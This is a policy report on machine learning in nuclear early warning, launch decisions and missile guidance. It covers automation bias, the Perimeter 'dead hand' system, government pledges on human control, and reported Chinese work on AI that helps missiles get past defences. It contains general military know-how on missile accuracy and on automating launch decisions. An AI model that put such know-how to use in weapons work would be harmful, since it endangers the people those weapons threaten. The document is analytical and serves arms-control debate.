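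Teaching people about AI may help, but the West Point results support this only indirectly. A short course could even backfire. An earlier study of 9,000 adults, by two of the same researchers, found a pattern resembling the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. Officers probably need to learn how their own system fails, in what conditions and how often, more than they need general lessons about AI.

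Some experiments also support making people accountable. Jovchevski and colleagues describe work by Skitka and others in which participants made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Holding them accountable for a different part of the task did not help. This suggests judging warning officers on how well they assessed the evidence rather than on speed, which is easier to measure and so could become the target.

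Studies cited by Jovchevski and colleagues found that explanations from the machine did not consistently stop people from accepting its wrong advice, and sometimes made them more likely to accept it. In one experiment, people who were told why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Changing displays and procedures may therefore matter as much as training. Earlier research found more automation bias when a machine recommended a specific action than when it only helped with analysis. That is a good reason for warning software to report what the sensors have detected without recommending a response. Jovchevski and colleagues also suggest "defeaters", features that show the user evidence against the machine's conclusion. For example, a missile alert could prominently state that no radar has confirmed the launch,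 though crews would need to know whether a radar should have detected it yet.

Jovchevski and colleagues also propose software that asks users to explain their reasoning or consider alternatives before they accept advice. They admit that the software is hard to use when decisions take seconds, and that people might learn to click through the questions. It seems more suitable for exercises and for reviewing alarms afterwards than for the first three minutes of a real alarm.

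Crews could also record their own assessment before seeing the model's, as the cadets did. That would make disagreements visible to commanders, but it would not eliminate strong automation bias. The pathologists also formed their own opinions first and still abandoned 38 of the better ones.

Regular exercises with staged failures would give crews the experience of failure that a reliable system rarely provides. They would also need to include many correct warnings, or officers might learn to expect a failure whenever the model reported an attack. Crews would have to practise on equipment separate from the live warning system, to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979.

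## Does faster warning give leaders more time, and what have governments ruled out?

If software could assess a detection in seconds, people might have more time to check the warning and think before the missile arrived. Critics fear that governments would use that time to act sooner. Both arguments depend on how many minutes software can save, and at what point in the process it saves them.

### Which minutes software can save

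The table shows Blair's timeline of a Russian ICBM attack. The last column gives estimates of the time that faster analysis could save at each step. These are inferred from what each step involves, not measured.

| Step | Minutes after launch | What sets the pace | Possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the plume | 0–1 | The missile has to ignite and climb | Seconds |
| Crews reach a first judgement | 1–4 | Checking and reporting the data | Up to three minutes |
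| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | Finding people and connecting them | Very little |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | Speaking and listening | None |
| Radars detect the missiles | 10–15 | The missiles' path and the radars' locations | None until the missiles come into view |
| The order goes out and ICBMs leave their silos | 17–27 | Security checks and launch procedures | None |

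Software cannot make a ground radar of this kind detect a missile below its horizon, and it cannot slow the warheads. The only step that consists mainly of analysis lasts three minutes. If software finished that step instantly and nothing else changed, the briefing would end at minute 7 instead of minute 10, and the president would have ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. That would be a large gain, but it is the most that software could add.

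A president briefed three minutes early would spend those minutes with satellite data alone, because the radars would still detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15. The crews could instead report at minute 4, as they do now, and use the three minutes to look for faults and compare their data with other command posts. The president would get no extra time, but fewer false alarms would reach the White House. This is probably the better use of the time, because the crews can see the sensor data.

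Some delays come from procedure, not analysis. The alarm of 3 June 1980 continued long after NORAD had found no missiles, because officers kept following their checklists. Better software would not have ended it sooner unless the checklists had also changed.

Extra time could even be harmful if it made a hasty launch possible, as it might in a submarine attack. In Blair's timeline, American ICBMs leave their silos five to ten minutes after the president stops deliberating. Suppose the submarine's first warheads land after 15 minutes and the president's briefing ends at minute 10. Even with an instant decision, the first ICBMs would leave only as the warheads arrived, so the president would have little reason to rush and would have to rely on a second strike. If software let the briefing end at minute 7, the president could launch some of the ICBMs by deciding within three minutes.

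### Where would the saved minutes go?

Many people who otherwise worry about AI in nuclear systems think it could give leaders more time. Chatham House argues that a model could recognise patterns faster than a person, and that leaders could use the extra time to decide and de-escalate. Hays thinks well-designed AI could make warning data clearer, which would leave time for longer conferences among more decision-makers.

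Some of the time savings could come before anyone alerts the president. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, gives the example of machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, and is meant to reduce false missile tracks. If it works, crews will spend less time on false tracks and have more time to examine doubtful ones. Commanders could not easily use the time saved this way to launch earlier.

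The pessimists have two arguments, the first of which is about speed itself. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, cite scholars who fear that machines will make decisions so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can step in. This argument applies better to systems that act without approval than to software that only informs a crew.

Agahi makes the other argument, that detecting a launch is different from deciding whether it is a genuine threat. That judgement depends on the political and military situation, which a model may not account for. A leader who learns of a launch two minutes earlier still has to work out whether it is an attack, a test or an accident. Faster detection helps only if the leader can use the extra time to find out more, for example by calling the other government.

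Agahi also cites the 2026 war with Iran, in which American forces used AI to identify targets and greatly reduced targeting time. She links the strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, to reliance on assessments that people had not adequately verified. AI's role in that strike is still disputed. The war is reasonable evidence that armed forces will use saved time to act faster when speed is the aim. It is weaker evidence of how a president would decide whether to answer a nuclear attack, because a president has far stronger reasons to wait.

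If an alarm arrives earlier and the last moment for launching stays the same, the president has more time to decide. That extra time is lost only if someone asks for a decision sooner. Advisers might do so because they fear losing their communications, and planners because they judge a system by how quickly it responds. What institutions reward therefore matters more than the software. The public evidence favours the pessimistic view that the extra time will be lost, because American and Chinese military sources mostly present speed as an advantage in itself.

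### The 90-second claim

The most dramatic prediction comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could compress its decision process "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less". Their study is one of more than 100 recent Chinese studies in a *New York Times* review, which Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. The quoted sentence contains no calculation and does not make clear which steps would shrink or when the 90 seconds would begin.

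The starting figure seems to be total warning time mistaken for decision time. It matches Hays's estimate of the total warning time for an intercontinental attack, and American officials have only part of that time to decide.

If the 90 seconds are counted from launch, they are too short for a sensible response. By then, in Blair's timeline, the crews would have had satellite data for about half a minute. The missile's engines would keep burning for at least another minute and a half, so nobody could reliably calculate where the warheads would land. Officers would not yet have begun contacting the president, which takes about five minutes.

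The figure is more plausible if it covers only the crews' assessment, which software might well cut from three minutes to 90 seconds. The researchers might also have been thinking of an American first strike, in which a president could decide as quickly or slowly as they liked because no missile would be incoming. That would fit the wider concern in the Chinese studies that AI could help American forces find and destroy China's missiles.

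American statements offer only weak support for the claim. In the AI passage of his 2025 Senate testimony, General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, promised to speed up decision-making and keep people involved, but he gave no target time. The 90-second figure is best understood as a Chinese estimate of what might happen, not as an American plan. The estimate could still be dangerous if Chinese planners believe it and conclude that their own forces must react as fast.

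### American policy

Cotton told senators in March 2025 that Strategic Command would use machine learning to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He asked for data scientists with AI expertise and saw opportunities to bring the technology into "the nuclear systems architecture". He said AI would remain subordinate to human authority and people would stay involved in every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

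The word "informing" extends this promise to warning crews, because they inform the president. On a natural reading, Strategic Command could not send a machine's assessment of an attack to the White House without involving a person. But the promise does not require that this person can see the sensor data or has enough time to dispute the assessment, so an officer who only read out a confidence score would arguably satisfy it.

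Mishra and Reiner compare the testimony with the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's official statement of nuclear policy. In the review, the Pentagon did not mention AI directly and promised only to adopt new technology for displaying information and analysing data in support of the president. Mishra and Reiner see the change as a sign that the use of AI in NC3 is gaining momentum. They are probably right, given the purchases described earlier, although some of the change may be in vocabulary, since much of what officials called data analysis in 2018 would be called AI in 2025.

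### China's early-warning counterstrike

China has built radars and infrared satellites that could let it fire back before an opponent's warheads explode, according to a Pentagon assessment that Richter and Tom cite. Analysts call this an early-warning counterstrike, which is a form of launch on warning. Launch on warning appeals to China because its nuclear force is fairly small.

Richter and Tom find that Chinese writing strongly emphasizes speed. A 2015 government paper listed early warning and rapid response among the capabilities that would help China's nuclear forces survive. A 2020 military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as necessary and has very little about false alarms. More recently, a Chinese military university praised the director of a missile-force research office for removing security measures that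 had slowed command and control, the clearest public example of an institution rewarding someone for speeding it up.

Richter and Tom cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the Chinese researchers mainly wanted to avoid missed attacks. American military analysts worried more about false alarms. The Chinese priority makes sense for a state that fears losing its missiles, but it leads to more false alarms.

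In several studies, researchers with links to the Chinese military use machine learning to combine measurements from different sensors and identify a ballistic missile. One team was connected with a missile test complex in Xinjiang. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide, without the delay that stricter confirmation rules would cause. But combining sensor data, by any method, may mean that crews can no longer treat the sensors as independent.

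Richter and Tom conclude from this literature that China prefers technical safeguards to political ones. The technical proposals include combining several radar scans before accepting a detection and studying which natural sources cause false detections by infrared satellites. Richter and Tom found no comparable proposals for political rules, such as limits on when leaders may act on a warning.

This conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Engineers writing in technical journals naturally propose technical solutions, and a government would probably keep its nuclear launch rules secret. Richter and Tom accept that nobody can assess China's requirements with high confidence from public sources. They list evidence that would change their minds, including separate assessments for each type of sensor, signs that fused results are only advisory, and political leaders discussing false alarms more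 often.

They also think China is unlikely to automate retaliation. An expert writing in the Chinese military's newspaper in 2021 argued against doing so, citing the false alarms of 1980 and 1983. In 2024 Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, warned that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Some people in China's public debate therefore understand the danger, even if they say little about reducing it by political means.

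### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union went further towards automation than any other state is known to have done. Its Perimeter system, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation if an American first strike killed the Soviet leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz describe how it worked:

1. Someone had to turn the system on.
2. A network of radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
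3. If the system detected an explosion, it checked whether its communications link to the leadership was still working.
4. If the link was dead, the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a protected bunker.

On this account, Perimeter was semi-automatic. The system determined who could order a launch, but a person still had to give the order. It used written rules, not machine learning. Because it waited for explosions instead of relying on missile warning, a false alarm like the one in 1983 would not have been enough to trigger it.

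Perimeter may have made launch on warning less tempting. Soviet leaders who trusted it knew that their forces could retaliate after their deaths, so they had less reason to act on an unconfirmed alarm. This benefit depended on the system working correctly. A nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might have looked like the attack Perimeter was built to detect, and the officer in the bunker would have had very little information for checking whether the attack was real.

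Much less is known about Perimeter today. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. Claims that Russia has since made it fully automatic or added machine learning are conjecture. Public sources do not show what sensors it now uses, when Russian leaders would turn it on, or how free the officer would be to refuse.

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz cite two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argue that the United States needs its own dead hand to deter an attack on Washington. Schwartz and Horowitz disagree because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and automation bias. They think a more secure second-strike capability would address the same fear more safely.

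### Would an automated threat be more believable?

Schwartz and Horowitz also consider a more aggressive use of automation. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. A leader might try to make the threat credible by handing the decision to a machine that will launch if the opponent crosses a line. This is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, so that only the other driver can swerve.

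They tested the idea in survey experiments with more than 100 serving British members of parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the British public. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if NATO intervenes. Some participants read that Russian leaders would control the launch in the normal way, while others read that an automated system would attack if Russian sensors and early warning detected a NATO intervention. The full study also included a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons.

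Members of the public who read about the automated system were more than 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would launch if NATO crossed the line. Among MPs, automation raised support for backing down by nine points.

These two results concern different questions, and the MPs' answers do not fit the theory neatly. The MPs were more willing to back down when the threat was automated, but on average they did not find it more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge the inconsistency and suggest that MPs may have thought nuclear use about equally likely in both cases but felt less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with a computer. That is possible, but they offered this explanation after the result.

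The nine-point difference among MPs could also be due to chance. If 100 MPs had been divided equally between two versions of the threat and had answered yes or no, the 95% margin of error on the difference would have been about 20 points either way. A finer rating scale could reduce that margin, but the result is still only suggestive in such a small group. The result from the public is more reliable. Schwartz and Horowitz also registered their predictions before running the experiments, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

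Members of the public thought the automated system was more likely to cause an accidental nuclear attack, but MPs did not. This is surprising, because the risk of an accident is much of what would make such a threat frightening. It is also a little worrying, because MPs are closer to real decisions and, in the scenario, a false alarm would directly trigger a launch by the system.

The automated threat could also backfire. Compared with the vague threat, it made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament.

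The experiment told participants that the system existed, but in a real crisis Russia would first have to convince its opponents of that. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that a state would be very unlikely to show its source code to an enemy, who might find a weakness in it, and that a state could gain from falsely claiming to have automated its weapons. They think most leaders would be unwilling to give up control, and they describe the effects they found as meaningful but modest. Still, the experiments show that a promise not to automate launch could be a disadvantage for a leader who was losing a war and wanted to make a more credible threat.

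### What governments have promised

The main promises so far all concern human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly committed to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. They made the commitment for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Cotton later used almost the same wording in testimony.

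In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). This was an important step because China had not joined the 2022 commitment. However, the principle is narrower than that commitment because it covers the decision but not the information that goes into it.

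The US Congress included a policy statement on AI in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. Hays quotes its central principle, that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section covers how weapons systems function, how forces confirm that an order is genuine, and the requirement for positive human action to carry out a president's decision. Although the section is law, the word "should" makes it closer to guidance than to a ban, and it does not forbid any particular use of AI.

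In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution calls for human control over these systems, so it goes further than the US-China principle. But General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and the United States and Russia voted against this one.

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026, American and Chinese experts whose dialogue helps inform official talks published proposals for AI safeguards. They warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). They wanted both governments to treat nuclear systems as off limits, keep major cyberattacks under human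 control and set up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

Little more than a week later, after a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The agreement might give leaders more time to decide than faster detection would, because a sensor can show that a missile has launched but only the other government can explain why. Such explanations help only if they reach the people watching the radar, which Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch did not.

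The leaders of the United States, China and Russia then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

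The dialogue could cover AI in early warning, but nothing requires it to. It has no date, venue or agenda (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026). The leaders announced no arms-control talks, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Bessent used the term "SI", short for super intelligence, which is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.

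Taken literally, this would be far broader than the 2024 principle. It would cover every military decision that uses AI, from missile warning to a drone's choice of target. The two countries are unlikely to have agreed to that much in a single conversation. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a narrower understanding about major military strikes and notes that neither government has explained how it will work. The understanding does not include Russia, and until one of the two governments publishes a text, it is mainly useful as a sign that the Trump administration has not abandoned the idea behind the 2024 principle.

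### What the promises leave open

Most of these commitments cover the decision to use nuclear weapons, but machine learning is being introduced into supporting work such as early warning and maintenance. The table shows what each commitment means for early warning.

| Commitment | Form | Effect on early warning |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Political commitment | A person must stay involved in actions critical to informing leaders |
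| United States and China, November 2024 | Political statement | None directly |
| Section 1638, United States | Policy statement in law | AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Non-binding resolution | Calls for human control |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | Understanding described by a US official | Unclear |

Even the broadest of these commitments would allow a learned model to detect a missile, merge the sensor data, judge whether an attack was under way and write the president's briefing, as long as a person remained involved. None sets an acceptable false-alarm rate, requires crews to keep separate access to each sensor, or sets a minimum time for the decision. A president who had 90 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation would still count as being in control under these commitments.

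Guidance and maintenance get even less attention, and no commitment in the table mentions a missile's onboard guidance. Section 1638 does not prohibit a learned guidance program, but it might cover one that affected a weapon's safeguards, because the section refers to how weapons systems function. Almost none of this language covers software that predicts which part will fail, although a wrong prediction could affect whether a weapon works.

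Governments choose this boundary because leaders do not want to lose control over nuclear weapons, so they give up little in normal times by promising to keep it. Limits on warning software would restrict projects that governments are already funding, some of which might reduce false alarms. A ban on all machine learning in early warning could therefore do harm as well as good. Rules about how crews use the software would be easier to defend, such as one that no launch decision may rest on a fused score alone.

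### Could anyone check?

Schwartz and Horowitz think a ban on automated launch would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to verify. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. It restricted missiles, bombers and warheads, which the two sides could count. But an automated launch system could look the same from outside as one that waits for a human order, and an inspector who examined the code could not be sure that nobody would change it the next day.

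Human involvement is even harder to verify than the absence of automation. Inspectors might confirm that an officer sits at a console, but they could not easily tell whether that officer examines the evidence or simply approves whatever appears on the screen. The difference might show only in exercises with staged false alarms. A state would be reluctant to let an opponent watch those, because the opponent would learn how to deceive its warning system.

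Schwartz and Horowitz still favour a binding agreement among more nuclear powers. A government would face more serious consequences for breaking a formal public promise, and they also want each government to write the promise into its own law. Intelligence from human sources or intercepted messages might reveal some violations, and other states could threaten sanctions in advance. Chatham House suggests extending the 2024 principle to all nuclear-armed states, or asking each leader for a separate declaration if a joint one is impossible. Either would be worth having but would rely mostly on trust.

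Some useful steps would be easier to verify. Governments could describe, in general terms, which kinds of sensor must agree before they treat an attack as confirmed, and who can cancel an alarm. An opponent could not fully verify this description, but could compare it with published research, purchases and behaviour during real alarms, much as Richter and Tom do with China. Launch notifications are even easier to check, because the other side's satellites will soon show whether a missile rose from the announced place at the announced time.

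## How are long-range missiles guided, and what could machine learning change?

Guidance steers a ballistic missile only for the few minutes before its engines stop. After that, gravity and the air determine where the warhead lands, unless it can manoeuvre. Government commitments on AI and nuclear weapons barely address guidance.

### Measuring motion from the inside

Nearly all long-range ballistic missiles rely on inertial guidance. Accelerometers measure how hard the engines are pushing the missile, and gyroscopes track which way it is pointing. The onboard computer adds up the acceleration over time to get the missile's speed, then adds up the speed to get its position. Inertial guidance uses no outside signal, so an opponent cannot jam it.

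Small errors accumulate because each estimate builds on the previous one. Accelerometers also cannot detect gravity. An accelerometer in free fall reads zero even as it accelerates towards the ground, so the computer has to calculate the pull of gravity from a stored model of the Earth.

Some missiles correct part of the accumulated error by sighting a star. The guidance computer compares the star's observed direction with its expected direction, and any difference indicates an error in the missile's estimate of its orientation. Navigation satellites such as GPS can supply position and speed directly, but an opponent might jam their signals or destroy them, so a state that wants its missiles to work in a nuclear war has good reason not to depend on satellites.

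Even a tiny error when the engines stop matters, because the warhead coasts for most of its path. If its speed were wrong by 10 centimetres per second (an invented figure) and it coasted for 25 minutes, multiplying the two would give a miss of 150 metres. The real miss could be larger, because a change in speed also changes the shape of the arc.

The standard measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads are expected to fall. If a missile had a CEP of 200 metres and its misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 94% of warheads would land within 400 metres of the aim point. A low CEP matters most against small, hardened targets such as missile silos.

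### Why submarine missiles were less accurate

Surveyors can measure a silo's position very precisely, but a submarine moves and spends its patrols underwater, where satellite navigation signals do not reach. Between position fixes, its crew depends on inertial instruments, which drift. If the submarine is 300 metres from where its crew thinks it is, an otherwise perfectly guided missile will miss by roughly that distance.

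An error in heading matters more because its effect grows with range. If the missile starts with a heading error of a hundredth of a degree and never corrects it, the warhead will land about a kilometre to one side of a target 8,000 km away.

The accuracy gap between submarine-launched and land-based missiles narrowed as submarines got better instruments and more precise position fixes. Star sightings were especially useful because they let a missile correct a heading error inherited from the submarine. Better testing also helped. In 1973 the US Navy commissioned a study of how to evaluate its missiles' accuracy, which led to a proposal to track test flights by satellite, more precisely than radar could. Engineers could then work out more reliably what had caused a miss. By the time the Trident II entered service in 1990, analysts generally considered it about as accurate as land-based missiles.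 This large improvement came from better measurements, without machine learning.

### What still makes a warhead miss

The remaining errors have four broad sources. The last column of the table is a judgement, based on the physics, of how much a learned model could help with each, since nobody has published results from testing such a model on a nuclear missile.

| Source of error | What goes wrong | Room for machine learning |
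|---|---|---|
| Instruments | The missile slightly mismeasures its own motion | Modest, mainly by finding patterns in test data |
| Gravity | The stored model differs from the Earth's real pull | Small, because scientists have already mapped gravity in detail |
| Launch position | The missile starts with a wrong position or heading | Small, because a better fix solves the problem directly |
| Atmosphere | Wind, air density and wear on the warhead alter its final descent | Small for a warhead that cannot steer, larger for one that can |

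Arthur and Kemp (2025), in *Emerging Accuracy of Ballistic Missile Guidance Systems*, examined how accurate ICBMs could become with inertial guidance, satellite navigation, or both. They simulated complete flights, including irregular gravity, atmospheric effects and instrument errors. For uncertain quantities, they ran the simulation many times with randomly chosen values. This let them calculate how much each source of error contributed to the total miss, both for warheads that can manoeuvre during reentry and for those that cannot.

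Based on these results, Arthur and Kemp think that combining satellite navigation with inertial guidance could make ICBMs more accurate. The study is better evidence about which errors matter than about the accuracy of any particular missile, because a simulation depends on its assumptions and governments keep the real instruments secret. The improvement would come from giving the missile an extra measurement. Using machine learning to process the existing measurements better would probably help less.

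The way errors combine also limits what software can do. Independent errors partly cancel, so the combined error is smaller than their sum and depends mostly on the largest one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that instruments contribute 150 metres of error, the atmosphere 80, gravity 50 and launch position 30. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 180 metres. A learned model that removed the gravity error completely would reduce this only to about 173 metres.

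### Why the gain is probably small for a ballistic path

Hruby and Miller write that machine learning is particularly useful when nobody can describe the relationship between the data and the result analytically. But Newton's laws describe the path of a warhead coasting through space very well, and a computer can calculate where it will land from its position and velocity when the engines stop. At best, a learned model would give nearly the same answer with less assurance that it was right.

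Machine learning is more useful on the ground, where engineers study test flights. Each flight produces a lot of data, and a model might find a faint error that appears only under certain conditions. Engineers could check the finding and add a fixed correction to the ordinary guidance software. The missile would still run conventional code, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice that machine learning had been used.

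The US Missile Defense Agency has invested in using AI to manage large data sets and optimise testing, according to a report cited by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024). This is only indirect evidence about guidance, because the agency works on stopping missiles, but it faces a similar problem of learning as much as possible from a few expensive flights.

As with attack detection, simulations can't fully make up for the shortage of real data, because a model trained on simulated flights would mostly learn the errors engineers already know about.

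People often mention navigation without satellites as another use for machine learning. It matters most for drones and cruise missiles, which travel for a long time at low altitude and may need to recognise their surroundings. In 2021 Hruby and Miller judged that AI still had trouble planning and controlling routes without GPS. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but ballistic missiles have less to gain because inertial guidance and star sightings already let them fly without satellites.

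### Vehicles that manoeuvre

Software has much more to do in a reentry vehicle that can steer. It may have to respond to the surrounding air until shortly before impact, and airflow at many times the speed of sound is difficult to predict. Heat can also damage the vehicle's surface and change how it flies. Hypersonic glide vehicles, which a rocket accelerates to high speed before they glide towards the target, spend much longer in the atmosphere than ballistic warheads do. The physics is harder to model in these conditions, and a learned model might capture useful patterns that engineers would struggle to write down.

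According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Accuracy of Hypersonic Weapons*, hypersonic weapons have no intrinsic accuracy advantage over ballistic missiles with manoeuvring reentry vehicles, which can already correct their course. The group adds that hypersonic weapons face particular difficulties with guidance precision and atmospheric effects. Machine learning has more room to improve these weapons, but it might do little more than make up for these difficulties.

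The stronger attraction of machine learning is probably the chance of getting past missile defences. A ballistic warhead follows a predictable arc, and a vehicle that changes course is harder to intercept. Osborn (2026) writes in *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles* that much of a glide vehicle's manoeuvring is programmed before the flight. Software that could alter the plan in flight would be a real change, whether or not it made the weapon more accurate.

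### What China is reported to be doing

Most public claims about learned guidance concern China. Osborn, writing for a US Air Force research institute, discusses a 2022 paper in which researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics proposed using a neural network to help glide vehicles avoid interceptors. He links the paper to a 2025 article in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, which credited the DF-17 missile and its glide vehicle with "stronger defense penetrating capability".

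That connection is weak. The newspaper's phrase could describe a faster vehicle or better manoeuvres programmed in advance, neither of which would require machine learning. Osborn himself recommends scepticism. He says it is unclear whether the Chinese military has put the research into any weapon, thinks the newspaper may exaggerate, and expects a complex neural network to have reliability problems. He also notes that the research seems to predate Golden Dome, the American missile defence project that such weapons might now have to get past.

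The summary of *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) goes further, listing precision guidance and manoeuvrability in China's DF-26 missile and glide vehicles among the functions into which China has integrated AI. In the overview, Saalman says only that the systems she covers are "thought to incorporate AI", and her sources include media and industry reports. "AI" could also mean rule-based software, which SIPRI says already assists with missile targeting and guidance. Her summary of American systems mentions diagnostics, maintenance, planning and testing, but not the onboard guidance of ballistic missiles.

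The *New York Times* review that reported the 90-second claim also covers Chinese research on missile defences. Stanciuc summarises one of its findings as China "testing" AI to help its missiles dodge defences. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, writes that the studies "examine" how AI could help hypersonic weapons and ballistic missiles evade those defences. Both could be describing the same work, since researchers often test ideas in simulation. But readers could easily take "testing" to mean flight trials, and neither summary gives evidence of any. Noude also points out that the review contains no official statement from Beijing.

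| Claim | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software assists missile guidance | SIPRI's review of earlier research | Documented use |
| Chinese researchers study learned guidance for glide vehicles | The 2022 paper that Osborn discusses | Published research |
| China's DF-26 and glide vehicles use AI in guidance | Saalman's survey, partly from media and industry reports | Reported, but the kind of AI is unclear |
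| China has flight-tested learned software for getting past defences | One summary that uses the word "testing" | Unconfirmed |
| An ICBM or SLBM in service uses learned guidance | None | Speculation |

Most of the missiles in these reports are not ICBMs. Osborn cites a Pentagon estimate that the DF-17 can fly 2,000 km, far short of the 5,500 km minimum for an ICBM. The DF-27, which also carries a glide vehicle, is the more relevant missile to watch because the same estimate puts its range at up to 8,000 km.

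A country could be working on learned guidance for an ICBM even though there is no evidence of it. SIPRI describes information about plans for AI in nuclear weapons as severely limited, and guidance software would be easy to hide. Still, SIPRI finds that people mostly discuss machine learning in nuclear guidance as a potential improvement, so stronger claims seem to warrant caution.

### Too few flights to learn from

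Flight tests of long-range missiles are infrequent. The US Air Force, for example, usually launches a few unarmed Minuteman IIIs a year, partly to check how the missiles are ageing.

With so few flights, engineers can't easily tell whether new guidance software is better. If ten test warheads gave a measured CEP of 200 metres, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 290 metres. Engineers would need roughly 350 flights each of the old and new versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% improvement from the impact points alone. In-flight measurements reduce that number considerably because they show where errors begin, but a learned model would still have far less data than models in most other fields.

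The test flights also follow different routes from those a missile would take in war. American ICBM tests cross the Pacific from California, while a missile fired at Russia would fly over the Arctic. The equations of physics apply on both routes, as long as the gravity model is good. A learned correction might instead rely on some feature of the Pacific route, and a few more tests there would not reveal the mistake.

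### Certification and predictable behaviour

Air Force rules would make a learned guidance program difficult, but not impossible, to approve. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) covers software that handles targeting data for a nuclear weapon. The Air Force may put only certified versions into service, and developers must ensure that a program cannot change its own instructions. Reviewers can compare the certified and operational copies bit by bit.

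A model whose parameters stayed fixed after training could pass that comparison, but one that kept learning in service would fail because it would no longer match the certified copy. The rules also count parameters and data files that affect a weapon's operation as software, so engineers who retrained a model would probably have to get it certified again, which would make updating it with new data much less convenient.

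Predictable behaviour also matters for another rule, which requires the program to prevent the weapon from arming if a software failure has corrupted the weapon's record of its own location or the target's. This protects against a computer that crashes or resets. A learned model might produce a wrong position while running normally, and the check might not detect the error.

These rules cover the Air Force's weapons, including the Minuteman III, but not the Navy's Trident II. They may have changed. Specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite them and expected to publish a new version later that year, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

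CEP is a poor measure of this kind of danger because it describes the middle of the distribution and barely reflects rare, enormous misses. Suppose learned software left the invented CEP of 200 metres unchanged for 98% of warheads but sent the other 2% some 50 km off course. The overall CEP would rise only to about 203 metres, yet one of those stray warheads could destroy a city that nobody had aimed at. Engineers could restrict how far a learned component may change the path, but a tight limit would also restrict any benefit.

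Horowitz and colleagues, cited by Hruby and Miller, expect AI in nuclear systems to be mostly rule-based because failure would be so serious. This forecast is sensible for the guidance of classic ballistic missiles, where the existing method works well and the possible gain is small. It is less certain for manoeuvring vehicles, because a state that doubts its missiles can get past an opponent's defences has more reason to accept an unpredictable program.

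If learned guidance enters service, it will probably appear first in shorter-range missiles with conventional warheads, which states can test more often and whose failures have less serious consequences. China's DF-26 can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Software developed for the conventional version of such a missile could later guide the nuclear one, and other countries might not be able to tell.

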